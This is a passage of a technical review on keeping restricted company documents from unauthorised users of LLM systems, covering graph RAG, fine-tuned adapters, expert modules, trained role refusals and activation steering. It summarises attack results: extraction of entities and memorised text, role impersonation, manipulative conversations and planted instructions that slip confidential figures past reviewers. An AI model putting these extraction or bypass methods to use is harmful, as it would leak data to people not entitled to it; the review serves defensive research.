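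Thornton suggests labelling each entity with all the tenants whose documents mention it, letting a user's search pass through the entity if her tenant is on the label, and checking permission only at the chunks. This is untested and could leak information, because in Thornton's system an entity enters the prompt with its three main relations, and one of those could come from another tenant's document. Dana is allowed to know that the Leeds office exists, but "Leeds office, closes in, March" comes from the memo, so she should see it only if she is on the memo's list. The safe arrangement is to label each relation with the documents that state it and to keep merged descriptions under the intersection rule.

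### What graph systems give away

*Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) studies a user who tries to extract a collection's contents by asking questions. It compares an ordinary RAG system with two graph systems, Microsoft's GraphRAG and the open-source LightRAG, on 5,000 Enron emails and 5,000 conversations between doctors and patients. The table shows the share of retrieved entities and relations that appeared in the answers when the user sought particular information. The ranges cover three language models.

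| Collection and system | Entities leaked | Relations leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Enron, ordinary RAG | 7–10% | 3–6% |
| Enron, GraphRAG | 52–74% | 41–74% |
| Enron, LightRAG | 50–61% | 44–60% |
| Medical, ordinary RAG | 23–24% | 13–14% |
| Medical, GraphRAG | 40–69% | 34–72% |
| Medical, LightRAG | 26–41% | 28–34% |

GraphRAG also leaked 542 to 727 personal details, such as phone numbers, from the Enron emails, compared with 46 to 53 for ordinary RAG. On the medical conversations, the graph systems leaked about as many targeted items as ordinary RAG did.

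The researchers conclude that graph systems leak less of the original text and more of its structure. The tests support the second claim well but not the first, because ordinary RAG leaked almost no verbatim text either, and the questions asked for entities and relations, not passages. The graph systems did repeat text word for word in up to 223 of 250 questions, but it was mostly descriptions that a model had written while building the graph. A company that protected only its original files would have left nearly all of this text unprotected.

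These systems had no individual permissions, so the figures measure what an account can extract from material it can already reach. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Graphs Don't Stay Secret* that a simple instruction to the model stops the 2025 attacks but not a newer one. They also found that two changes to how the retrieved data is presented reduce the remaining leak but do not eliminate it.

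Liu, Zhang and Wang also tried summarising the retrieved material before the model wrote its answer. On the medical data, this reduced leakage when the user probed at random, and rewriting in new words worked better than picking out sentences. When the user asked about something specific, summarising didn't reduce leakage of the targeted information, and it sometimes exposed more entities and relations. The summariser works from the user's question, so it discards irrelevant material and keeps what the user was after. If the retrieved material includes the memo and Dana asks what is planned for Leeds, a good summary will be mostly about the closure.

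## Keeping documents apart inside fine-tuned weights

A summary is at least a separate text, so software can store a list of readers beside it. Fine-tuned weights hold no separate text for any document. During training, the software shows the model a passage x, measures the error L in the model's predictions of each next word, and moves the weights W a small step η in the direction that reduces the error:

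W ← W − η ∇L(W, x)

If x is the restructuring memo, this step changes the same weights as training on the sales plan or the canteen menu. Afterwards, the model uses all of W to answer both Dana and the chief executive, and its answer depends on the words of the question but not on who typed them.

Inspecting the answers does not fix this. Data loss prevention tools look for patterns such as account numbers, but, as Bhatt and colleagues point out, they cannot detect whether an answer comes from training documents that the person asking is not allowed to read.

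### What fine-tuned models give away

Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, fine-tuned the open models Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on five passes through the training data, then compared their answers to training questions with their answers to new questions of the same kind. On SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, the fully fine-tuned Mistral model gave the exact answer to 91% of the training questions and 23% of the new ones, while Llama did so for 68% and 20%. The difference was still large when they trained only an adapter. Mistral then gave the exact answer to 62% of the training questions and 20% of the new ones.

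A model fine-tuned this way can repeat a short fact to anyone who asks. The test used the exact training questions, which an employee would rarely type by chance, so ordinary questions would probably reveal less.

Longer passages are harder to recover. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) prompted models with the first 32 tokens of a mathematical document and had them generate the next 256, ten times for each of 10,000 documents. A document counted as extracted if at least one attempt matched the original almost exactly.

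| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Trained on public text without these documents | 0.1% |
| Trained further on these documents, in three passes | 1.6% |
| Combined model that includes the one above as a component | 0.7% |
| Trained on a different, small collection in 100 passes, as a check | 60% |

The 0.1% are probably documents whose opening allows only one likely continuation. Training on the documents accounts for about 150 extractions in 10,000, and the attacker needed the first two dozen words of each document. The last row shows how much the extraction rate depends on repetition. Companies often fine-tune with several passes over a small collection, so their rates could be well above 1.6%. Shi and colleagues also counted only near-exact copies, so the reported rates leave out documents whose content a model reveals in other words.

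### Training only on what every user may read

Bhatt and colleagues conclude from such leaks that a company should give a person access to a fine-tuned model only if she is authorised to read every document in its training set. They reason that access to a model must not give anyone information she is not authorised to have, and that any training document may appear in its output in some form, whether an attacker is trying to extract it or a colleague is drafting an email.

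They then argue that no existing defence is certain to prevent this. Removing duplicates and personal details from the training data makes memorisation less likely, but it can leave in other confidential information, such as a plan to close an office. Differential privacy gives a guarantee, but its standard form protects one document at a time. Suppose training satisfies it with ε = 0.1, so that no single document can raise the probability of any answer by more than about 11%. Dana is not allowed to read any of the company's 500 executive papers, many of which may discuss the same closure. For all 500 together, the guarantee weakens to ε = 50, which allows them to raise an answer's probability by a factor of up to e⁵⁰, so it gives no practical protection.

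Even if no defence is certain, the company can make sure that the user may already read anything the model reveals. The base model learned from public data, so only the fine-tuning documents matter. If Dana may read all of them, the model cannot reveal a forbidden one.

The rule satisfies the requirement, and the proof takes one line. It is more debatable whether a company needs a rule this strict, because the argument treats any chance of a leak as a failure. Jayaraman and colleagues also hold that standard, and reject probabilistic protection for access control altogether. But Shi and colleagues consider a small leak acceptable if the data's owners do, and recommend differential privacy for anything private or sensitive. An extraction rate of 1.6% may well be tolerable for old product manuals, but it isn't for the memo, since Dana can ask as many questions as she likes and needs only one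 true answer.

The rule treats a model like a summary of its whole training set, so only people with access to every source may use it. With thousands of sources, there may be no one who qualifies, so the company has to choose the training documents and the users together.

Bhatt and colleagues represent the access lists as a graph that links each person or group to the documents they may read. A choice of users and documents is safe if every chosen user is linked to every chosen document, a pattern called a biclique. If an administrator has already decided who should use the model, the software goes through the documents once and keeps those that all of these users may read. Otherwise it looks for the biclique with the most links.

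Suppose Dana's company has 1,000 documents that all 5,000 employees may read, 30,000 that only the 200 people in sales may read, and 500 that only the three executives may read.

| Users of the model | People | Documents all of them may read | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Sales | 200 | 31,000 | 6,200,000 |
| Executives | 3 | 1,500 | 4,500 |

The software would choose the sales model. Finding the largest biclique exactly can take impractically long, so the researchers use a shortcut like the one in the table. For each distinct access list, they collect the documents that everyone on it may read, add anyone else who may read all of those documents, and count the lines. This finds the maximum whenever the best set of users is already one of the access lists, which is likely where a few lists govern most documents. The method counts each group as one entity,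 so a group of three can count as much as a group of 3,000. The researchers suggest adding weights for importance later.

The table's last row shows the rule's drawback. Few companies would train a model for three people, so the most sensitive documents would usually stay out of training. The all-staff model serves everyone but learns only from documents that were never secret inside the company.

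Microsoft built a version of the method into Copilot Tuning, which lets large customers fine-tune models on their own SharePoint files. Microsoft's guide for administrators, written before April 2026, described the service as still an early-access preview for customers with at least 5,000 Copilot licences. According to Microsoft's overview page, the service leaves out any file that the model's intended groups are not allowed to read. However, the owner can change who may use the finished agent at any time, and Microsoft does not describe checking the training files' access lists again when that happens. If the service does not check them again, an owner who shares a sales agent with a colleague in purchasing undoes the protection.

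### Conversations with several participants

Bhatt and colleagues require everyone involved in an interaction to have permission, and this rule covers the model as well as the retrieved documents. When the head of human resources asks the assistant to draft an email to Dana, the system may use only a model whose training documents both may read. Copying in a third colleague narrows the choice further. Groups with mixed permissions would often end up with the all-staff model.

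If a recipient is outside the company, there may be no fine-tuned model that all participants are allowed to use, and the system then has to fall back on a general public one. This is a considerable loss, because a company most wants its own vocabulary and house style in proposals and letters to customers.

The researchers make an exception when a person reviews each draft and explicitly agrees to the use of a document that the recipient is not allowed to read. An assistant that sends messages by itself must leave the document out. The reviewer must agree before the model reads the document, because a recipient can plant instructions that make the model disguise a confidential figure as a harmless detail, which the reviewer would probably miss. The exception also assumes that anyone who may read a document may share it. Under the exception, the finance director could tell Dana about the closure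 without asking the chief executive.

### An adapter for each security domain

Separate models for separate readers become much cheaper when they share a base. An adapter of the LoRA type leaves the base model's weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that an input x produces

Wx + BAx

Jayaraman and colleagues used adapters of rank 64, so B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows. If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, A and B together hold 524,288 numbers, about 3% of the 16.8 million in W. Training on the memo changes only A and B, so a server can keep one base model in memory and load the adapter that suits each user.

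Each security domain groups company documents that require the same credentials. The system trains a separate adapter on each domain's documents. When a user signs in, the system looks up the set of domains S_u that she may read and uses only the corresponding adapters.

The paper calls a response relevant to a user's domains, S_u, if the model produced it with the weights trained on documents from S_u, plus weights that belong to no domain. The access control is correct if every response to every user is relevant to her domains. Relevance depends on which weights were used, so even an answer that misses the point of the question can be relevant. The researchers prove that their three designs are correct, and the proof follows almost directly from how the software routes documents and questions. The proof assumes that the system identifies users correctly and that nobody can alter her own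 list of domains.

Training a separate adapter on each group's documents comes close to meeting the strict requirement for weights. If Dana's adapter trained only on sales documents and the base model only on public ones, the answers she gets would be the same as if the memo had never existed. This guarantee depends on sorting the documents correctly. If an email in the sales folder quotes the memo, the quoted text becomes training data for the sales adapter.

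An auditor also needs a way to check that the running system does what the proof assumes. The paper proposes a measure called access advantage:

E[relv(f(q), S_u) ⊖ relv(f(q), S_v)] ≥ α

Here q is a question about the domains in S_u, S_v is a set of domains that does not overlap with S_u, and f(q) is the model's answer. The score relv runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how much the answer reflects the given domains. The symbol ⊖ stands for a comparison of two scores, such as subtraction, and E is the average over questions and sets of domains. For example, the auditor signs in as someone with access to the sales domain and asks a sales question, then signs in as someone without access and asks it again. The average difference between the two scores should be at least α, a threshold the auditor sets.

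The paper measures this with two indices. The utility gap index is the average difference in answer quality between the right adapter and a wrong one. The domain distinguishability index uses membership inference on training data. With one domain's adapter active, the auditor tests whether that domain's training records can be distinguished from another domain's.

The researchers trained Llama and Mistral on five public collections. When each user had a single domain, the utility gap was largest on SimpleQA, at about 0.5, and the distinguishability score (an AUC) was 0.98 to 0.99. On PubMedQA the utility gap was close to zero. The researchers had made its ten domains by grouping similar articles from one medical collection, so a wrong adapter answered almost as well as the right one. The distinguishability score there was 0.77 to 1.00, depending on the test and the model.

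Users with access to several domains are harder to serve, and the three designs handle them differently. Activate switches on all of a user's adapters and averages their effects. Merge combines the trained adapters into one in advance. Union trains a new adapter on the pooled documents of each combination of domains. The table shows the utility gap for Llama for users with two domains, measured by exactly correct answers.

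| Collection | Domains | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cyber security) | 3 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 3 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| RCV1 (Reuters news) | 4 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| PubMedQA (medical articles) | 10 | At most 0.01 on a measure of matching phrases | Same | Same |

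Activate and Merge scored low because the combined adapters had become worse at their own subjects, which reduced the right adapters' advantage over the wrong ones. The low scores were not a sign that forbidden documents had leaked. Merge did better than Activate with three or more domains, and Union kept its advantage with more than four.

Union's drawback is the number of adapters it can require. With n domains there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is 1,024 for ten domains and over a million for twenty. A company needs adapters only for the combinations that someone has access to, and the researchers expect these to be far fewer. But they list scaling beyond a handful of domains as a limitation, along with deep hierarchies of overlapping domains. They also did each training run only once.

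Keeping documents in separate adapters can also reduce accuracy for permitted users. On new SimpleQA questions, a single adapter trained on all ten domains gave exact answers to 17% with Llama and 20% with Mistral. The separate adapters gave exact answers to only 2% and 3%, probably because each was trained on about a tenth of an already small collection. On the other collections, separation reduced accuracy only slightly, except on WMDP with Llama, where accuracy was 49% with separate adapters and 60% with a single one.

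### Why adapters combine badly

Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *AdapterSwap*, had already tried one adapter for each access group. They treated 21 websites as groups and used perplexity to measure how well models could complete a page from its first half. Perplexity describes the model's uncertainty about each next token, and a perplexity of 2 is like choosing between two equally likely tokens. Across four base models, perplexity was 1.9 to 4.2 when the user had access to the page's website and 15.2 to 68.0 otherwise.

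Those results used one adapter at a time. When the system averaged the two most promising adapters, perplexity rose from 2.4 to 19.5 for Llama 2 and from 3.1 to 588 for Google's Gemma. With three adapters, it reached 25.8 and 1,456. Each page came from a single site, so a second adapter had little to contribute, but increases this large suggest that it also made the first less effective.

*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adapters interfere with each other because they change the shared weights in overlapping directions. The researchers used a type of adapter that separates the direction of a change from its size, and compared plain averaging with averaging the directions as points on a sphere. The two methods performed almost identically on SimpleQA, with about 0.5% of answers correct for Llama and 1.2% for Mistral. The researchers conclude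 that the adapters interfere later, when the model processes their combined output.

The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. In the same paper's audit, Llama scored 0.7% without any domain adapter and 12.4% with the right one. If those scores are comparable with the merging results, both ways of merging had lost nearly all the knowledge in the adapters, which left little room for one method to outperform the other.

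Some systems avoid the problem by using one adapter per question. *Secure LLM inference* (Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues) describes an open-source gateway from IBM that checks the user's role, department and clearance, then picks the permitted adapter that best matches the question. If the user has access to no adapters, it uses the base model alone. The paper reports no measurements. When a question needs both sales and personnel knowledge, a user permitted to see both would get an answer that draws on only one.

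Choosing an adapter can leak a little information about forbidden documents. AdapterSwap ranks adapters with a statistical model that Fleshman and colleagues fitted to sample documents from every group. It removes forbidden adapters from the ranking, but the order of the rest can still depend on forbidden documents, much as keyword search rankings can depend on hidden files. Fitting the model separately for each set of permitted domains would prevent this.

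### What a distinguishability score can show

Jayaraman and colleagues count a high distinguishability score as good access control. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues measured an average score of 0.65 on three SimpleQA domains and took it as a warning, since anything above 0.5 means the model's behaviour reveals something about its training data. By their reading, the 0.98 that Jayaraman and colleagues reported would be much worse.

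The meaning of a high score depends on who has the adapter. A high score for the sales adapter shows that it carries clear traces of the sales documents. Dana may read those documents, so the traces give her nothing forbidden. But an outsider who steals the adapter file, or a colleague who gets it through a routing error, can use the traces to tell which documents the company trained on. The two studies' numbers are also hard to compare. The PermDoRA adapters had a quarter of the rank of the other study's adapters, and their training included a penalty for moving far from a shared starting point. Both differences probably left weaker traces.

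A high distinguishability score is evidence that the system loaded the correct adapter. As a control, Jayaraman and colleagues trained one adapter on all the data and only named the domain in each prompt. The scores were mostly close to 0.5, so the index does reflect a lack of separation between domains.

This test would not reveal one misplaced document. Suppose a clerk mistakenly puts the memo into the sales training set, and the auditor compares sales documents with the 500 executive papers, including the memo. If the test separates the two kinds perfectly but does no better than chance on the memo, the AUC falls only from 1 to 0.999. To protect the memo, the auditor would have to test whether Dana's adapter recognises executive papers any better than similar papers that no adapter has seen. The AUC for that comparison should be 0.5.

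### Modules trained to work together

FlexOlmo combines separately trained parts with much less damage. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer holds several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Shi and colleagues first trained a public model with 7 billion weights. For each of seven restricted collections, they then copied the public expert and trained the copy on that collection alone, alongside the frozen original. Each new expert was therefore trained to work with the same public one. The router has a separate row of numbers for each expert, so deleting an expert and its row removes it without further training.

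On 31 tasks, the combined model scored 52.4 on average, against 42.4 for the public model. In a smaller comparison with four experts, it scored 47.8, while an ordinary model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much. Keeping the collections apart therefore did little harm to performance. Training the experts without the frozen partner lowered the average from 46.7 to 38.8, which suggests that much of the problem with merged adapters comes from training each in isolation.

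Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and left its other abilities largely unchanged. In principle, a company could switch on only the experts that match a user's permissions. Seven restricted experts allow 128 combinations without further training, but the researchers tested only a few, and none with real permissions. The collections were public texts used as stand-ins for closed ones. Each expert trained on 50 billion tokens, and one department's files would be a tiny fraction of that.

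Removal is also not quite complete if the builders take an optional last step and tune the router's rows together on public text that resembles each restricted collection. The remaining rows then depend slightly on the removed collection, because it influenced which public text was chosen. Skipping the step lowered the average score from 52.4 to 51.3, a small loss for a company that wants a strict guarantee of removal.

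*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that dividing a model's weights rigidly by permission is impractical, because restricted knowledge and general abilities are nearly impossible to separate without making the model worse. It proposes instead to steer a shared model's internal activations according to the user's permissions. This is a strong objection to trying to find and isolate a document's contents in a finished model, but adapters and experts don't require that search because they keep the documents separate from the start. The separate adapters' poor SimpleQA results support the claim that separation reduces quality, though FlexOlmo suggests that large collections and coordinated training can make up most of the loss.

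### Taking a document back out

Suppose the chief executive takes the finance director off the memo's access list after the company has trained an adapter on the 500 executive papers. An administrator can immediately stop the finance director from using the adapter by changing one entry in the system's map, but she then loses access to the other 499 papers as well. To restore that access, the company has to train a new adapter without the memo, because the memo now belongs to a different security domain.

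Retraining is also the reliable way to remove a document that nobody should have any more. Fleshman and colleagues deleted documents from the training data and retrained only the adapters that had seen them. Perplexity on the deleted documents rose from 1.4–2.9 to 11.9–25.8. Mistral's typical probability for each correct next token fell from about 71% to about 6%. Retraining one adapter took as little as 1/80 of the computation needed to fine-tune on the whole collection.

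That saving depends on how many adapters contain the document. Under Union, each domain appears in half of all possible combinations, so with ten domains and every combination in use, the company would have to retrain 512 adapters to withdraw the memo. Under Merge, it would retrain one adapter and repeat the merging, which is much quicker. Union gives the best answers but therefore takes the most work to correct. PermDoRA adds a shared baseline adapter beneath all the domain adapters, and if a restricted document had gone into that baseline, deleting a domain's adapter would not remove the document.

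Researchers have also tried to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen a document, which they call unlearning or, for single facts, knowledge editing. The company would then not have to retrain the model. Fleshman and colleagues object that editing methods cannot guarantee the complete removal of any particular training example. A test can show that the model no longer answers the tested questions, but Dana may ask a different one. Deleting an adapter avoids this problem because the base model never learned from the memo.

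Bhatt and colleagues leave permission changes to future work, and Microsoft's Copilot Tuning shows how such changes can cause problems. The service makes a full copy of the selected files, called a snapshot, and records their permissions at that moment. Later permission changes don't affect the model until an administrator updates the model's own permissions. The original files' retention and data loss prevention rules don't apply to the snapshot, which Microsoft keeps for as long as the agent is active, up to two years. If someone whose data was used in training makes a valid legal request for deletion, the customer has to retrain the model.

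Disabling Copilot Tuning may not stop people from using existing tuned agents. One passage of Microsoft's guide says that it does, but the guide's table and a later passage say that existing agents keep working. An administrator who needs to act quickly can block the agent, which restricts its use immediately. Deleting the agent removes both the model and the snapshot.

Microsoft recommends fine-tuning for stable content and a particular style, and ordinary retrieval for information that changes daily. The same division works for permissions. Dana's company could teach a model its house style from documents that all staff may read, keep the memo out of training, and let the assistant retrieve it for the three executives. If one of them loses access, the company can update the label in the index without changing the weights.

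## Training one model to check the reader's role

When a company trains separate adapters on different sets of documents, software outside the model decides which adapters to use for each reader. The company could instead train one model on all the documents, tell it who is asking, and teach it to refuse whatever that person's role does not allow. It would then have only one model to train and serve, however many roles it had, and would not need to combine adapters.

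Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, define the goal exactly. Let x be a request, r the asker's role, y the answer, and A(r) the set of requests that role may make, including everything open to the roles below it. Then

if x is in A(r): P_role(y | x, r) = P(y | x, r), the model's ordinary answer
otherwise: P_role(y | x, r) = 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else

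No software enforces the second line. Training the model on many forbidden requests followed by refusals only makes refusals more likely. Researchers need two error rates to measure the effect, the share of forbidden requests that the model answers and the share of permitted requests that it refuses. They need both because a model that refuses every request leaks nothing but is useless.

### Rules written into the prompt

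The simplest version needs no training. The company writes its rules, such as that sales staff may not see executive papers, into the instructions sent with every question and relies on the model to apply them.

Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, compared this with two stronger designs on a task where the model must turn a question into a database query or refuse. They gave each of 233 databases four roles, from one that can read everything to one that can read only a few harmless tables. In the two-model design, one model writes the query and another checks it against the role's permissions. In the trained design, the model learns when to refuse from examples in the Spider collection. They also tested on BIRD, a harder collection with longer lists of permissions.

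| Design | Spider: forbidden requests let through | Spider: refusals that were wrong | BIRD: forbidden requests let through | BIRD: refusals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt (GPT-4o-mini) | 29.2% | 8.8% | 23.8% | 35.1% |
| Two models (GPT-4o-mini for both) | 13.8% | 10.7% | 5.3% | 22.5% |
| Trained model (Mistral 7B) | 7.1% | 6.4% | 19.3% | 43.8% |

Training worked best on the kind of database it covered. On BIRD, the trained model let through more than three times as many forbidden requests as the two untrained models. All three designs got worse as the permission lists grew longer. Klisura and colleagues recommend keeping external checks wherever decisions affect sensitive data.

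A program determined the right decision for every test question by comparing the tables and columns the question needed with the role's permissions. A company could run the same program on each query, or let the database do the check. The test is therefore a good measure of how well language models imitate an exact check, but it gives little reason to replace that check with a model.

### Learning roles from examples

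Almheiri and colleagues invented two companies with 20 roles each. In one, everyone reports directly to the chief executive, and in the other, department managers come in between. They trained models on 6,000 examples at a time, each pairing a request with a role that may or may not be allowed to make it. Some models only classified whether to grant the request, and others answered it or refused. The ranges below cover six models for each approach and two sets of requests.

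| What the model learned to do | Forbidden requests granted | Permitted requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Small text classifier says yes or no | 18–77% | 4–7% |
| Language model says yes or no | 20–34% | 2–12% |
| Language model answers or refuses | 24–50% | 5–23% |

The models that answered or refused directly rejected 76% to 100% of requests from roles that do not exist in the company, but only 50% to 76% of requests from real roles for something reserved for another role. Dana's case is the harder one because she has a real role.

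The test may have been harder than enforcing a real policy. For one set of requests, the researchers grouped general-purpose instructions by similarity and assigned the groups to roles, so the models had to infer the boundaries between topics. But real access lists don't follow topics. An all-staff announcement about Leeds and the restructuring memo can concern the same closure, and only their access lists show who may read each one.

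Training also fixes the access policy in the model. If Dana moves to human resources, the company only has to change the role it sends with her questions. But if the chief executive opens the memo to all managers, the model needs more training because it has learned to refuse them. Almheiri and colleagues did not test changing roles after training.

### Signals that users cannot write

A role label in a prompt is text, like the user's message, so a user can claim authority she does not have. Almheiri and colleagues tested a small Llama model on such claims. It resisted 70% of them, and 87% after training on similar examples.

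Two systems with similar names try to make the signal harder to fake. In *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the signal is a secret key of ten random tokens in the system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's message. The researchers trained three Llama models to answer medical questions, or questions about invented authors, only when the key was present. The models correctly decided whether to answer 99.7% to 100% of the time on the medical questions and 94.8% to 98.1% of the time on the questions about invented authors.

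Liu and colleagues found that no wrong key unlocked anything, but they tested only ten random keys at each of three lengths. An attacker is more likely to get the key through a leak than by guessing ten tokens, because every authorised user shares one fixed key. The design also has only two access levels, with the key and without it.

In Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025), in *sudoLLM*, the signal runs through the wording of the question itself. A small language model rewrites every question before the main model sees it. The researchers split the less common words at random into two halves, one for trusted experts and one for everybody else, and left the 500 commonest words available to both. When the small model rewrites a question for a user in group g, the score of each candidate word w becomes

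score′(w) = score(w) if w is common or belongs to g's half
score′(w) = score(w) − 10 otherwise

Subtracting 10 makes a word about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times less likely relative to the others. The question keeps its meaning, but its vocabulary now shows which kind of user asked it. The researchers then trained the main model to answer questions in the experts' vocabulary and to refuse medical and legal questions in the other vocabulary. Copying an expert's wording does not help a layperson, because the system rewrites that too.

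The table shows results on four sets of medical and legal questions that the training had not used.

| Main model and method | Forbidden questions answered | Permitted questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 5–53% | 0–18% |
| GPT-4o, trained on the original wording | 52–99% | 0–3% |
| GPT-4o, trained on rewritten questions | 0–0.2% | 1–15% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, instructions only | 75–100% | 0–5% |
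| GPT-4.1-mini, trained on the original wording | 86–100% | 0–0.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, trained on rewritten questions | 2–43% | 0–5% |

After ordinary training, both models refused every forbidden question that resembled the training questions, but they mostly failed on new ones. A company that tested only on familiar questions would have missed these failures. Rewriting fixed them almost completely for GPT-4o, but the smaller model still let through up to 43% of forbidden questions.

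Saha and colleagues also tried conversations designed to draw the model into answering. These succeeded 0.4% to 0.6% of the time against GPT-4o with rewritten questions, and 6.6% to 21% of the time against GPT-4o with instructions alone. Against GPT-4.1-mini, they succeeded 23% to 44% of the time even with rewriting. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the same manipulated conversations in the experts' vocabulary, 93% succeeded, so the protection depended on the vocabulary. The researchers say their method adds no security if a layperson can reach the main model without going through the rewriter.

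### Making the model state its decision

*Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has to write out a permission check before it answers. The prompt contains labels for the user's permissions and for each retrieved passage or available tool. The model writes which permissions the request needs, then which ones the user has, then whether they match, and only then answers or refuses. The researchers trained it on examples with users who had the right permissions, users who had the wrong ones, and members of the public who had none.

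The tests covered three small open models and five public collections. Some questions relied on knowledge in the weights, some on passages in the prompt, and some on tools. For permitted users, accuracy ranged from 1.5 points above ordinary fine-tuning to 10.3 points below it. The models refused close to 100% of forbidden requests.

The paper tested three models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous science, using one ordinary prompt and eight attempts at manipulation. No model answered more than 0.27% of the questions from users with the wrong permissions. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered 6.5% of questions from members of the public without manipulation and up to 9.1% with it, while the other two answered at most 0.27%. An adapted version of SudoLM, which the paper used for comparison, answered 79% to 100% of unmanipulated questions from users with the wrong permissions, but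 SudoLM has only one key and had to distinguish several permissions in this test.

Li and colleagues also report that separate sub-models of the kind in *Permissioned LLMs* do not fully block leakage, because they still answer some forbidden questions correctly. This counts every correct answer as a leak, but the untuned base models already got 28% to 48% of the hazardous science questions right from public training data. Under the strict requirement, an answer that the model could give without the restricted documents is not a leak.

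For retrieved passages and tools, the model's written check compares labels, which a few lines of ordinary code can do without error. The model is needed only for knowledge in its weights, because facts there have no labels and something has to judge which permission a question requires.

To test whether the written check controls the answer, Li and colleagues inserted false statements into it, such as a mismatch for a user whose permissions matched. The refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%, which is good evidence that the model follows its written decision. A mistaken "match" would therefore probably release the answer, but Li and colleagues did not report results for that case.

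### Steering the model while it answers

A model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token at every layer, and these determine what it writes next. Two systems adjust the activations according to the user's permissions without changing the model's weights.

AAAC, the system in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, starts by running sample questions for each department through the model and averaging the activations. The average for a department is its anchor. When a user asks a question, the software measures how far the activations h lie from her department's anchor c_p. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far, it refuses. In between, the software shifts them:

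h′ = h + α(c_p − h) − β Σ_j (c_j − h)

The middle term pulls the activations toward the user's anchor, and the last term pushes them away from the anchors c_j of departments she cannot access.

On 11,000 invented questions about five departments, attempts to impersonate another role succeeded 8% to 10% of the time with AAAC, 28% to 31% with rules in the prompt, and about 90% with no rules. The paper's main measure, the rate of permission violations, counts restricted terms in the answers. It is less informative because it was only 2.5% to 4.7% even without rules. AAAC brought it below 1%. Each test was a single question, so it is unknown how well AAAC works when a user assembles an answer over a long conversation.

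Permit, from Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, relies on a regularity in how permissions change activations. The researchers gave a model the same question under different permissions and found that 13 directions out of 3,584 accounted for 80% of the change in Qwen2.5-7B. They therefore adjust only a small set of directions:

h′ = h + αRᵀ(W_k R h + b_k − R h)

R reduces the activations to those few directions, and W_k and b_k are small sets of learned numbers for permission level k. Rᵀ turns the adjustment back into a change in the full activations.

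They tested it on records from a hospital system, with the forbidden fields already in the prompt. The answer score (F1) combines the share of stated facts that were right with the share of permitted facts that appeared, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: answers that leaked | Answer score | Qwen2.5-7B: answers that leaked | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 96.8% | 0.85 | 97.0% | 0.77 |
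| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.83 | 42.2% | 0.54 |
| ControlNet, an earlier steering method | 1.0% | 0.62 | 17.7% | 0.62 |
| Permit, better version | 0.0% | 0.83 | 2.5% | 0.80 |

With prompts that tried to override the rules, Permit leaked in 1% of cases on Llama, compared with 14% when the rules were put in the prompt. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and describe Permit as strengthening existing access control rather than replacing it.

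Because these permissions name particular fields of a record, software could delete the forbidden fields before building the prompt. Steering would be more valuable when the model needs records that it may use but not disclose, since software can't delete those. Permit was built for this kind of control, but the test covered only questions about which fields a user may see.

### A model that judges from outside

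*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as a guard around a RAG system. The guard reads the question and a plain-language description of the user's role, then decides whether the question may proceed. Once the system has written an answer, the guard checks that against the role too. Administrators can change a role by editing its description, without any training.

The researchers used spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons, which the rules reserve for certain kinds of character. They wrote 389 questions, 261 of which the system should have blocked. With the best of four models, the system let through 9% of the forbidden questions and blocked about 28% of the permitted ones (calculated from the published precision and recall). A conventional filter that matched roles against document tags let through 2% of the forbidden questions and blocked about 25% of the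 permitted ones, partly because its search failed to find relevant documents.

The language model had learned about the game from public text and sometimes answered from memory, which would not happen with a memo it had never seen. The filter's 2% is therefore not quite a failure of the filter.

The guard would probably do worse on a question like Dana's. A sales manager in Leeds has good reason to ask what is planned for the Leeds office, so only the answer suggests anything improper. In the experiment, checking questions alone caught 60% of forbidden requests with the best model, and checking answers alone caught 87%, which is consistent with this. Lorenzo and colleagues concede that the remaining errors may rule out the method where access control has to be absolute.

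### Whether a learned refusal is access control

The objection to all the trained versions is that the memo remains in the weights. The same weights process Dana's question and the chief executive's, and only a learned tendency to refuse keeps the memo from Dana. An access rule has to hold every time, even against people trying to break it. Bhatt and colleagues' rule for fine-tuned models requires permission to read every training document, so it would bar Dana from such a model however reliably the model refused.

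Even perfect refusals would fail the strict requirement, because Dana can infer from a refusal to discuss the closure of Leeds that there is something to guard. A company could hide this by having the model refuse every question about the future of any office, but then people with harmless questions would be refused too.

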